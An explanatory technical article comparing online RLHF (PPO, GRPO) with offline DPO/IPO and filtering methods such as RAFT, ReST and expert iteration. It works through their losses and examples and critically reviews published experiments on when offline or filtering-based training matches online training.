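# When offline and filtering-based training matched online RLHF, and how to judge such results

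## Online, offline and filtering-based training: what is being compared

Preference learning teaches a language model which of several possible answers people prefer. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, names the president, gives his dates in office and stops.

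Researchers disagree about how best to run this stage. Controlled experiments have often found that a model learns preferences better from answers it generates during training (online training) than from a set of answers fixed beforehand (offline training). But offline training is cheaper and much simpler to run, and several well-known models seem to have done fine with it. Others seem to have done fine with an even simpler method, which is to sample several answers, keep the best, and train the model to imitate them. Whether these cases contradict the experiments depends on exactly how the methods differ, and they usually differ in more than one way.

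### The objective and the losses

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Lowering the loss makes the given answer more likely. SFT needs someone to supply a good answer, and nothing in it marks any answer as bad.

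Preference pairs add that information. An annotator (or another model) looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. To turn such choices into a score, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

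Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a difference of 2 gives the answer with the higher reward an 88% chance. A reward model is a network fitted to the pairs by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. It can then score answers that no annotator has seen. In mathematics and programming, a program can often compare the final answer with the known one, or run the unit tests, and return 1 or 0. This is called a verifiable reward, and it needs no reward model.

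With a reward in hand, the usual goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that an unconstrained policy would exploit those mistakes.

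Proximal policy optimization (PPO) pursues this goal by trial and error. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) according to its advantage $A_t$, which is how much better things turned out than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a value model, a second network that trains alongside the policy. The loss is

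$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was fresh. The clipping works as a brake. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, once a good token has become 20% more likely, pushing it further no longer lowers the loss. This lets PPO take several updates from one batch of answers without running too far from the policy that produced them.

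A value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that report) and measures each one against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

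Every token of answer $i$ gets this advantage when the reward covers the whole answer. GRPO is otherwise close to PPO and uses the same clipping, but it puts the KL penalty directly in the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model as well, and the sampling with it. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, derives it step by step. The KL-regularized objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model and reweights each answer by its reward:

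$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy: $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss on pairs:

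$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Its gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the policy ranks them in the wrong order. Lambert points out that both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster, because the loss depends only on the gap between them.

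Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a close relative, and it matters here because the best-known comparison of online and offline training used it. Write $\Delta$ for the difference of the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, without the $\beta$. Then

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps shrinking as $\Delta$ grows, so a policy can drift towards putting all its probability on single answers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this weak regularization as one of two reasons for IPO; the other is a doubt about whether the reward behind DPO always leads to a good policy. IPO sets a target for $\Delta$ and penalizes overshooting it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of winner against loser by about 150 relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms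 Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes that, because this gain is fixed, IPO can reach zero loss and still leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference model strongly favoured the loser.

### Three questions inside "online versus offline"

Published comparisons of online, offline and filtering-based training usually involve three separate differences: where the answers come from, how often new ones replace them, and how the loss uses them.

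Training methods can differ in where the answers come from. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call learning on-policy when the answers come from the current model and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including earlier versions of the same model. They distinguish this from whether learning is offline or online, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed. Two teams could therefore both report "offline DPO" after training on very different answers. One might sample ten answers per prompt from its own SFT model, score them, and run DPO on the result. The other might download pairs that a dozen other models wrote. The first team's model was likely to give the answers it was trained on, at least when training began, while the second team's model might never have produced anything like its training answers.

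Training methods differ in how often they refresh the model that generates the answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies this with a parameter $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes. At $s = 1$, every update uses answers from the latest policy. At $s = \infty$, the generating model never changes, which is ordinary offline training. The paper also tests values of 5, 10 and 100. Some teams train in rounds, where they train on a whole dataset, generate a new one with the resulting model and repeat. This corresponds to a value of $s$ between 100 and infinity, and much of what people call offline DPO is training of this kind.

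The methods also differ in their loss. *DeepSeekMath* compares them by the coefficient each puts on the gradient of an answer's log-probability. SFT gives every answer a coefficient of 1. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps the best answers and imitates them (RAFT is a standard form), gives 1 to the answers it keeps and 0 to the rest. DPO gives a positive coefficient to the winner of a pair and a negative one to the loser. PPO and GRPO use the advantage, which can take either sign and any size. Tajwar and colleagues call the push that lowers an answer's probability a negative gradient, and treat it separately from on-policy sampling. In their experiments each helped on its own, and the two together could help more.

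| Method | Who wrote the answers | When new answers arrive | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | Never | Imitates all of them |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one pass | The starting model | Never | Imitates the winners |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, repeated | The current policy or a recent version | Every round, or every step | Imitates the winners |
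| Offline DPO or IPO | The starting model, other models or people | Never | Contrasts pairs |
| DPO in rounds | A recent version of the policy | Every round | Contrasts pairs |
| Online DPO or IPO | The current policy | Every step | Contrasts pairs |
| PPO | The current policy | Every step or every few steps | Weights by advantage, from a value model |
| GRPO | The current policy | Every step or every few steps | Weights by advantage, from the group |

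The most common comparison, PPO against offline DPO, changes all three columns at once. If PPO wins, we can't tell from the table which column was responsible. A tie is just as hard to interpret, because a loss from, say, a badly trained value model could have cancelled a gain from fresh answers.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy produces four answers: 408, 398, 418 and 308. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0.

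RAFT keeps the correct answer, 408, and runs SFT on it. The coefficient is 1 for that answer and 0 for the three wrong answers, which therefore don't affect the update.

DPO trains on pairs, and pairing the correct answer, 408, with each of the three wrong answers gives three. Some teams use fewer pairs; Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, draw one right and one wrong answer at random. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, each pair contributes $+\beta/2$ to its winner and $-\beta/2$ to its loser. With $\beta = 0.1$ and all three pairs, 408 gets a total of +0.15 and each wrong answer gets −0.05.

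GRPO subtracts the mean reward, 0.25, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, as does *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ gives +1.5 and −0.5. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

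The ratio is 3 to 1 for DPO and for every version of GRPO. So on this prompt, DPO on all three pairs and GRPO move the model in the same direction at the first step, if we ignore how each method adjusts for answer length. The updates differ only in size, which the learning rate can offset. Bay and Yearick prove that, for 0/1 rewards in general, GRPO's update is the average direction of the right answers minus the average direction of the wrong ones, with this difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. RAFT uses only the average direction of the right answers.

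DPO and GRPO differ in what they do next. Offline DPO reuses the same four answers on its next pass, and its updates shrink as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. GRPO discards the four answers and samples four more from the updated policy, which might now get two right or make a new mistake. Offline DPO's dataset can't include mistakes that the policy first makes during training, because the dataset was fixed before training began.

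Unanimous groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, also affect the comparison. If all four answers are right, RAFT can still train on them, but DPO cannot form a pair and every GRPO advantage is zero. If all four are wrong, none of the three methods gets a training signal, assuming that RAFT keeps only correct answers. By the formula in Bay and Yearick, a prompt that the policy solves a quarter of the time yields a unanimous group of four about 32% of the time. They put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. The same number of prompts can therefore provide rather different amounts of usable training signal for different methods.

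### The finding to beat

The result that any claim of parity has to reckon with comes from Google DeepMind. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, avoided the PPO-against-DPO muddle by using a single loss, IPO, in both arms. The offline arm trained on a fixed set of pairs. The online arm trained on pairs that the policy had just generated. (Anyone checking the formula will find $\beta/2$ as the target gap in their main text. Their appendix implies $1/(2\beta)$, which also fits their remark that a larger $\beta$ means stronger regularization.)

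They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model for each of four public datasets (OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and users' side-by-side votes on chatbots from Chatbot Arena) to stand in for human raters without limit. They used each model to relabel every pair in its dataset and treated its judgments as the truth from then on. The offline arm ran IPO directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online arm, they first trained a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to judge the policy's fresh answers. The policies also had 770 million parameters and started from the same SFT model.

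This design removes the obvious explanation for an online advantage, which is access to more information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such as in a video game, an agent that keeps playing keeps collecting true scores, so it beats one that studies old recordings. Here the online arm trained without access to the golden model. It had only a proxy trained on the same pairs the offline arm used, so it appeared to have no extra information.

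Tang and colleagues plotted each saved checkpoint's KL divergence from the SFT model against its win rate over a fixed opponent, as judged by the golden model on 2,048 prompts. In both the online and offline runs, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, as usually happens when a policy over-optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what people want. At a given KL, the online runs generally had a higher win rate, and their peak was higher on all four datasets. The peaks differed more on summarization and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

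They then looked for the cause. If the online arm did better only because it saw a better range of answers, an offline run on everything it had generated, in shuffled order, should catch up. It mostly didn't, though it came much closer on Chatbot Arena. They also tested whether the offline data were just poor, but using pairs written by a strong, fully trained online policy did not raise the low offline win rate. Offline training did improve when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, so that the data resembled what the policy was producing when training began. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly without closing it.

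In one of these follow-ups, Tang and colleagues tested a form of filtering by replacing IPO with imitation of the better answer in each pair, which amounts to rejection sampling with two candidates. Online training kept its advantage on two of the three datasets they discuss for this loss. On Chatbot Arena the advantage vanished, and at high KL the offline version was if anything slightly ahead. The standard evidence against offline training therefore includes a case where offline training with a filtering loss matched online training.

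The handling of hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before training, supports the main result. The offline arm got a sweep over three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while the online arm ran on one fixed configuration. That configuration came from earlier work with extensive tuning on the summarization task, but on the other three datasets the offline arm had the tuning advantage and still did worse.

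A big gap in the comparison is compute. Online training has to generate answers throughout and train an extra preference model, and Tang and colleagues did not try to equalize the compute used. They used KL as the budget, which is a sensible way to compare how much quality two policies gain for a given amount of drift, but it doesn't measure compute. A team with a fixed number of GPU hours could accept everything in the paper and still rationally pick offline training. The setting was also narrow: small T5-family models that were well behind the state of the art even in 2024, a simulated judge, and training prompts drawn from the same pool as the test prompts. They left out PPO because its loss has no natural offline version, so the experiment provides no evidence about it.

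As of 2024, there was good evidence, from one controlled setting, that fresh answers help when all else is equal. Later results are mixed. Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO did much worse than its online and semi-online versions, while *CroCo* (2026), a study of cross-lingual preference tuning, found that offline DPO did better than online DPO when a separate reward model did the scoring.

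### What a counterexample has to show

A real counterexample would compare a run trained on a fixed set of answers with an online run that started from the same model, used the same preference information and was tuned as carefully. Their final scores would have to differ by no more than a margin stated in advance, on a measure that neither run had trained against. Few of the famous cases meet all these conditions, and many were never meant to. A company that ships a good model trained with DPO has shown that DPO can be part of a good training recipe, but not that online training would have been no better, unless it also trained an online version.

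Some apparent counterexamples do not use fixed data. A team that trains with DPO, generates new answers with the improved model and trains again is renewing its data, though slowly. Tang and colleagues write that an offline algorithm on a repeatedly updated stream of data "is effectively an online algorithm". They expect careful data generation to remove much of the handicap of offline methods, and do not think these methods must always lose. Other apparent counterexamples do not give both arms the same preference information. If the offline arm trains on answers from a stronger model, it gains knowledge that the online arm never had, so a tie is weak evidence about the effect of sampling.

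Tajwar and colleagues argue that whether offline training can truly match online training depends on how often the starting model already produces the best answers. If it gives high-reward answers fairly often, offline imitation can work well without fresh samples or a downward push on bad answers. If it hardly ever produces the best answers, a fixed sample of its output will contain few of them, and fresh samples and the downward push both start to matter. This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes parity on an easy task weak evidence about a hard one.

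"Filtering-based" is the label most likely to mislead, because it describes the loss but not where the answers come from. *DeepSeekMath* compared two filtering runs that differed in this respect, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks. The offline run trained on correct answers sampled from the SFT model. The online run used the same filter and the same loss, but sampled answers from the current policy. The two were about level early in training, as one would expect while the policy still closely resembled the SFT model, but the online run later pulled clearly ahead. A comparison stopped early would therefore have shown parity. GRPO did better than either run, but it also replaced the correctness check with a learned reward model, so its advantage can't be attributed to its loss alone.

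## Fine-tuning on a model's own best answers: RAFT, ReST and expert iteration

Filtering is the simplest of the methods that seem to rival online reinforcement learning. The model is trained with SFT on its own best answers, and most versions then repeat the process with the improved model. PPO usually has to keep four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model). A filtering run can load its models one at a time, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues point out in *RAFT* (2023), which introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning.

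An older name for this idea is expert iteration, which comes from research on game-playing programs. In that research, a slow tree search found better moves than the network could find alone, and the network learned to imitate them. With language models, the "expert" is usually the same model with its bad answers filtered out.

### Sample, score, filter, fine-tune, repeat

Published versions differ at every step, and some of the differences affect what a comparison with PPO or GRPO can show.

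Sampling involves choosing how many answers to draw per prompt and a temperature, which sets how random the choice of each token is. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took one answer per problem by greedy decoding, meaning the model always picked its most likely next token. They got worse models at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, because more of the correct answers came from wrong reasoning. Their model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, was weak at mathematics. Teams with stronger models have mostly sampled many answers at higher temperatures. Dong and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 slightly lowered the final reward at eight answers per prompt but made the output more varied. Sampling 32 answers per prompt more than made up for the lower reward.

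Mathematics and code can be scored with a verifiable reward, while translation and chat need a reward model. Checking only the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. This is a risk with STaR's rationalization step, in which the model is given the correct answer to a problem it failed, writes reasoning that leads there, and then trains on that reasoning as if it had never had the hint. Rationalization helped on commonsense questions (72.5% against 68.8% without it) but hardly at all on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) also tried it in *Beyond Human Data* and got many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

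The filter can keep the top answer or every answer above a threshold. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, even if that answer is poor. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) uses a rising threshold. Its "Grow" step generates translations, which takes a lot of compute. Several "Improve" steps then reuse those translations, fine-tuning on the ones that score above 0.7, then above 0.8, and so on up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. ReST-EM, the variant by Singh and colleagues, uses rewards of 0 and 1. Every threshold in between selects the same answers, so it needs only one fine-tuning pass per round. It also keeps at most ten solutions per problem, since easy problems would otherwise fill the dataset.

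Each new round of fine-tuning can start from the current model or from the original one. RAFT and ReST keep training the current model. STaR and ReST-EM use the latest model to write the answers, but train the original pretrained model on them. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on programming problems. Scores on the training task were similar, but restarting from the original model gave much better scores on a different programming benchmark.

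| Method | Answers sampled per prompt | Answers it keeps | Model that each round fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, greedy | Correct ones, with or without a hint | The pretrained model |
| RAFT | 8, 16 or 32, at temperature 0.7 to 1.0 | The highest-scoring one | The current model |
| ReST | Several | All above a rising threshold, plus human data | The current model |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64, at temperature 0.7 | Up to 10 correct ones | The pretrained model |

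The best number of rounds depends on the data. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ReST-EM reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so generating new answers with the updated model helped a little more than collecting extra answers in one round. On the programming problems, which had a training set about a third the size, test scores fell in the second round while training scores kept rising.

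### One filtered step is a policy-gradient step

Filtering looks like supervised learning, but its first step is also a reinforcement learning step. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model so that its average reward rises fastest. For one prompt it is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

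which follows from writing the average as a sum over answers and using $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. To estimate it, sample $n$ answers from the current policy and average. If every reward is 0 or 1, the wrong answers drop out:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the direction of an SFT step on the correct answers, and the constant in front only changes the step size. Zelikman and colleagues observed this about STaR.

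GRPO also subtracts a baseline, the group's mean reward, from each reward. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one and so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ is zero. Lowering the probability of wrong answers therefore has the same effect as raising the probability of right ones, when averaged over enough fresh samples.

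With only a few samples, the baseline matters because it reduces noise. If the model always gets a prompt right, GRPO makes no update, while filtering makes whichever answers the model happened to sample more likely and other correct answers less likely. Over many steps these random shifts can add up, and the model may end up with only a few ways of answering.

Real filtering runs depart from the equation in several ways. Zelikman and colleagues list two in their own method. They use greedy decoding, which explores less than sampling, and they take many gradient steps on the same batch, so after the first step the answers no longer come from the current policy.

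When each round restarts from the pretrained model, one model generates the answers and a different one is trained on them. Singh and colleagues justify this with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for problems with hidden variables. The expectation step defines a target distribution, $q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\, \pi_t(y \mid x)$, which is the last round's policy restricted to its correct answers. The maximization step fits a model to that target by maximum likelihood, and the fit can start from any weights. If both steps are solved exactly, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never decreases from one round to the next.

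The filter also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the model gets three answers out of four right on one prompt and one out of four on another. Pooling all the correct answers gives the easier prompt three times as many examples. Keeping one correct answer per prompt gives them equal weight, and the average update for a prompt with pass rate $p$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, r = 1\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p$$

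So this version maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate, which gives a prompt with a 10% pass rate ten times the weight it would have in the ordinary policy gradient. That assumes at least one sampled answer is correct, which often isn't the case on hard prompts. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that giving every prompt the same number of samples biases the kept answers towards easy prompts. They instead set the number of samples for each prompt based on its acceptance rate and the size of its gradients. This made RAFT converge two to four times faster, and in some runs with Qwen models RAFT then beat GRPO. But the same change also improved GRPO, so these results don't show which loss is better.

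### Early wins over PPO

Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and reported an average reward of 2.294 for RAFT against 2.077 for PPO. RAFT took 5 to 7 hours, depending on the number of samples, and the fastest PPO setting took 8.7 hours. On 100 prompts, human raters preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times, with 20 ties.

The PPO baseline in this comparison was weak. PPO ran out of memory, so it trained only small added matrices (LoRA, low-rank adaptation), while RAFT updated the whole model. The tuning covered three KL penalties and two learning rates, with most other settings taken from a software package. The headline result also didn't use the PPO run with the highest reward. That run, which had a smaller KL penalty, reached about 2.16 but was somewhat less fluent, and human raters preferred RAFT to it by only 44 to 32. RAFT reached about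 the same reward, 2.143, with eight samples per prompt, though its headline result used 32 samples per prompt.

Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReST with PPO on German-to-English translation. With one Grow step and four Improve steps, ReST reached an average reward of 77.8, against 71.6 for PPO, which had a similar amount of training data. A second Grow step raised ReST's reward to 83.1 but doubled the number of samples. The PPO policy lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST lost none. This suggests PPO was exploiting the reward model.

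But ReST and PPO were both trained against the reward used to compare them, and human raters never compared the two. The raters preferred every ReST variant to supervised training, but their ranking of the variants differed from the ranking by reward. They rated the model with one Grow step highest, although a second step raised the reward further. So the model that scored 83.1 after two Grow steps probably doesn't translate better than the one that scored 77.8 after one.

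*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test with verifiable rewards. It compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Expert iteration sampled 96 answers per question at temperature 1.0, dropped wrong and duplicate ones, and restarted training from the pretrained model each round, which the researchers found crucial. On GSM8K, starting from a model with supervised training on the task, expert iteration solved about 48% of problems at 7 billion parameters and 53% at 13 billion, against 46% and 51% for the best PPO variants. Without the supervised data, PPO was ahead by one point at both sizes. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration solved 58% and 69%, against 44% and 52% for PPO.

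Starting from the supervised model, PPO reached its best GSM8K score after about 60,000 answers, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory needs slowed it down.

Havrilla and colleagues attribute the similar results to a lack of exploration. Given 96 tries per problem, every 13-billion-parameter model that began with supervised data solved between 81% and 88% of problems, whichever method had trained it. If no method finds solutions that the starting model couldn't already find, a more sophisticated algorithm has little to gain. They also warn against applying the result to human preferences, where earlier studies had found that PPO did better. They suggest that PPO's clipping and KL penalty, which plain expert iteration lacks, protect it from over-optimizing an unreliable reward model.

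### RAFT against GRPO on mathematics

The strongest case for filtering comes from Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics, and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, Meta's small general model. The prompts came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration the current policy wrote four answers to each of 1,024 prompts, and a program checked them. Xiong and colleagues report tuning batch sizes and learning rate for every method. Each score below is an average over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem at temperature 1.0.

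| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not run |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Reinforce is the plain policy gradient with PPO's clipping and a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Reinforce-Rej is the same, except that it skips prompts whose four answers are all right or all wrong. Iterative DPO repeats DPO in rounds. Its result is the least comparable because it came from a different codebase.

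Plain RAFT tied with PPO on Qwen but trailed GRPO by 4 points. RAFT++ closed nearly all of that gap with two borrowings from PPO. Each iteration makes several updates from one batch of answers, so by the later updates the answers are slightly stale. RAFT++ corrects for this by importance sampling: it weights each token by $\rho_t$, the same ratio as in the PPO loss, so tokens that the current policy would produce more often count for more. It also clips the weight. Since RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, the clipped term for each token simplifies to

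$$\min(\rho_t,\; 1+\epsilon)$$

PPO's clipping, which limits further increases for tokens that have already gained probability, was essential. Importance sampling without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, presumably because a few tokens with very large weights dominated the updates.

On Qwen, handling slightly stale answers added 3.8 points, while going from RAFT++ to GRPO, which adds wrong answers and advantages, added only 0.2. On LLaMA, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8 points. A gap of 0.2 is too small to rank two methods without error bars. It is also smaller than the gap between PPO and GRPO, so anyone who compared filtering with PPO alone would have concluded that filtering was better.

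### What the wrong answers contribute

The final scores don't show that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed sharply at around iteration 100, after which GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO with both models. Once it was low, the policy produced fewer different lines of reasoning, which left less variety to filter.

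They tested this by raising RAFT++'s upper clipping limit on LLaMA from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. Entropy stayed higher, and the run did better than ordinary RAFT++ in the later stages, which supports the explanation. It also means that training can get some of the benefit of wrong answers without using them.

Training on wrong answers had both benefits and drawbacks. On LLaMA, Reinforce, which uses all of them, scored 3.4 points below RAFT++, which uses none. In further LLaMA runs, Xiong and colleagues removed different kinds of prompts from Reinforce's training. Removing prompts for which all four answers were wrong improved training reward the most, while removing those for which all four were right had little effect. When all four answers are wrong, Reinforce makes them less likely without favoring any particular alternative, so the probability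 they lose can shift to any other answer. GRPO and RAFT avoid this because neither gets a training signal from such prompts.

They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it implicitly discards prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. One of their own runs doesn't fully fit this explanation. Subtracting the mean reward also removes the contribution of these prompts to the update, so it should have brought the same benefit, but it increased the KL divergence and did not improve the reward. Something about the updates on prompts with both right and wrong answers must matter too, but these runs, which track reward on the training problems, don't show what it is.

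RAFT and GRPO were both online, training on answers from the current policy at every iteration, so their near-tie isn't evidence that a model learns as well from a fixed dataset. The comparison tests whether online training needs wrong answers and advantages, and for a few hundred iterations on these problems it hardly did. Iterative DPO, the paper's only method that learned from pairs of answers, also refreshed its data.

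### One pass of filtering on a harder test

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tests the version that Xiong and colleagues left out, in which the starting model writes all the answers once, before training begins. In the artificial task, the model must apply filters and transformations to a range of integers and report a result such as a count, sum or median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on 100 prompts, with three runs per method.

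GRPO ran for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of eight prompts, for a total of 19,200. The filtering arm drew the same number at the start, 192 per prompt, and fine-tuned on the correct ones. Tuning favoured filtering, which got 27 trial runs across its versions, while GRPO used a single recipe that came largely from earlier work. On 300 test problems with greedy decoding, the results were:

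| Training prompts | Filtering once | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Only those the base model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The untrained model scored 67.3, so one pass of filtering barely changed the score. In the last row, GRPO had more samples because the filtering arm kept only those belonging to the 73 selected prompts. The other two rows match the number of samples and show nearly the same lead for GRPO, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. The comparison in the last row was planned. GRPO's answers hit the length limit more often, which counted against them. GRPO would still lead on the test set even if every cut-off answer from the filtering arm were marked right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong. On a separate set of harder problems, too many GRPO answers were cut off to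 support a conclusion.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the base model solved 29%, the filtering runs 23% to 30%, and GRPO up to 58%. It helps explain this that hard prompts made up about a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 correct answers, or 7%. That share is fixed in a dataset sampled once from the starting model, whereas GRPO's share of usable answers from hard prompts can grow as the policy improves.

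Refreshing the data a few times helped somewhat. Three rounds of filtering, with new answers in the second and third, scored 70.1 on the selected prompts, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The remaining 7.7 points reflect two differences together, since GRPO refreshed its answers at each of its 300 steps and also learned from wrong ones. No arm refreshed at every step and imitated only correct answers. Such an arm would essentially be RAFT, which came close to GRPO in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues. The two studies used different models, tasks and numbers of samples, so together they only suggest that frequent refreshing may explain most of the gap. Running the missing arm would test this much better.

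How accuracy is measured may also matter. With answers sampled at temperature 1.0, Chaudhry found that filtering raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but greedy accuracy barely changed. A control run that rewarded the model only for stating an explicit answer within the length limit reached 60.3% on the same measure, so better formatting and stopping can produce large gains in sampled accuracy. Xiong and colleagues also measured accuracy at temperature 1.0, so some of the jump from 23.6 to the fifties on Qwen could come from better formatting and stopping. Every method could easily make those gains, which would make the methods look more alike than they are.

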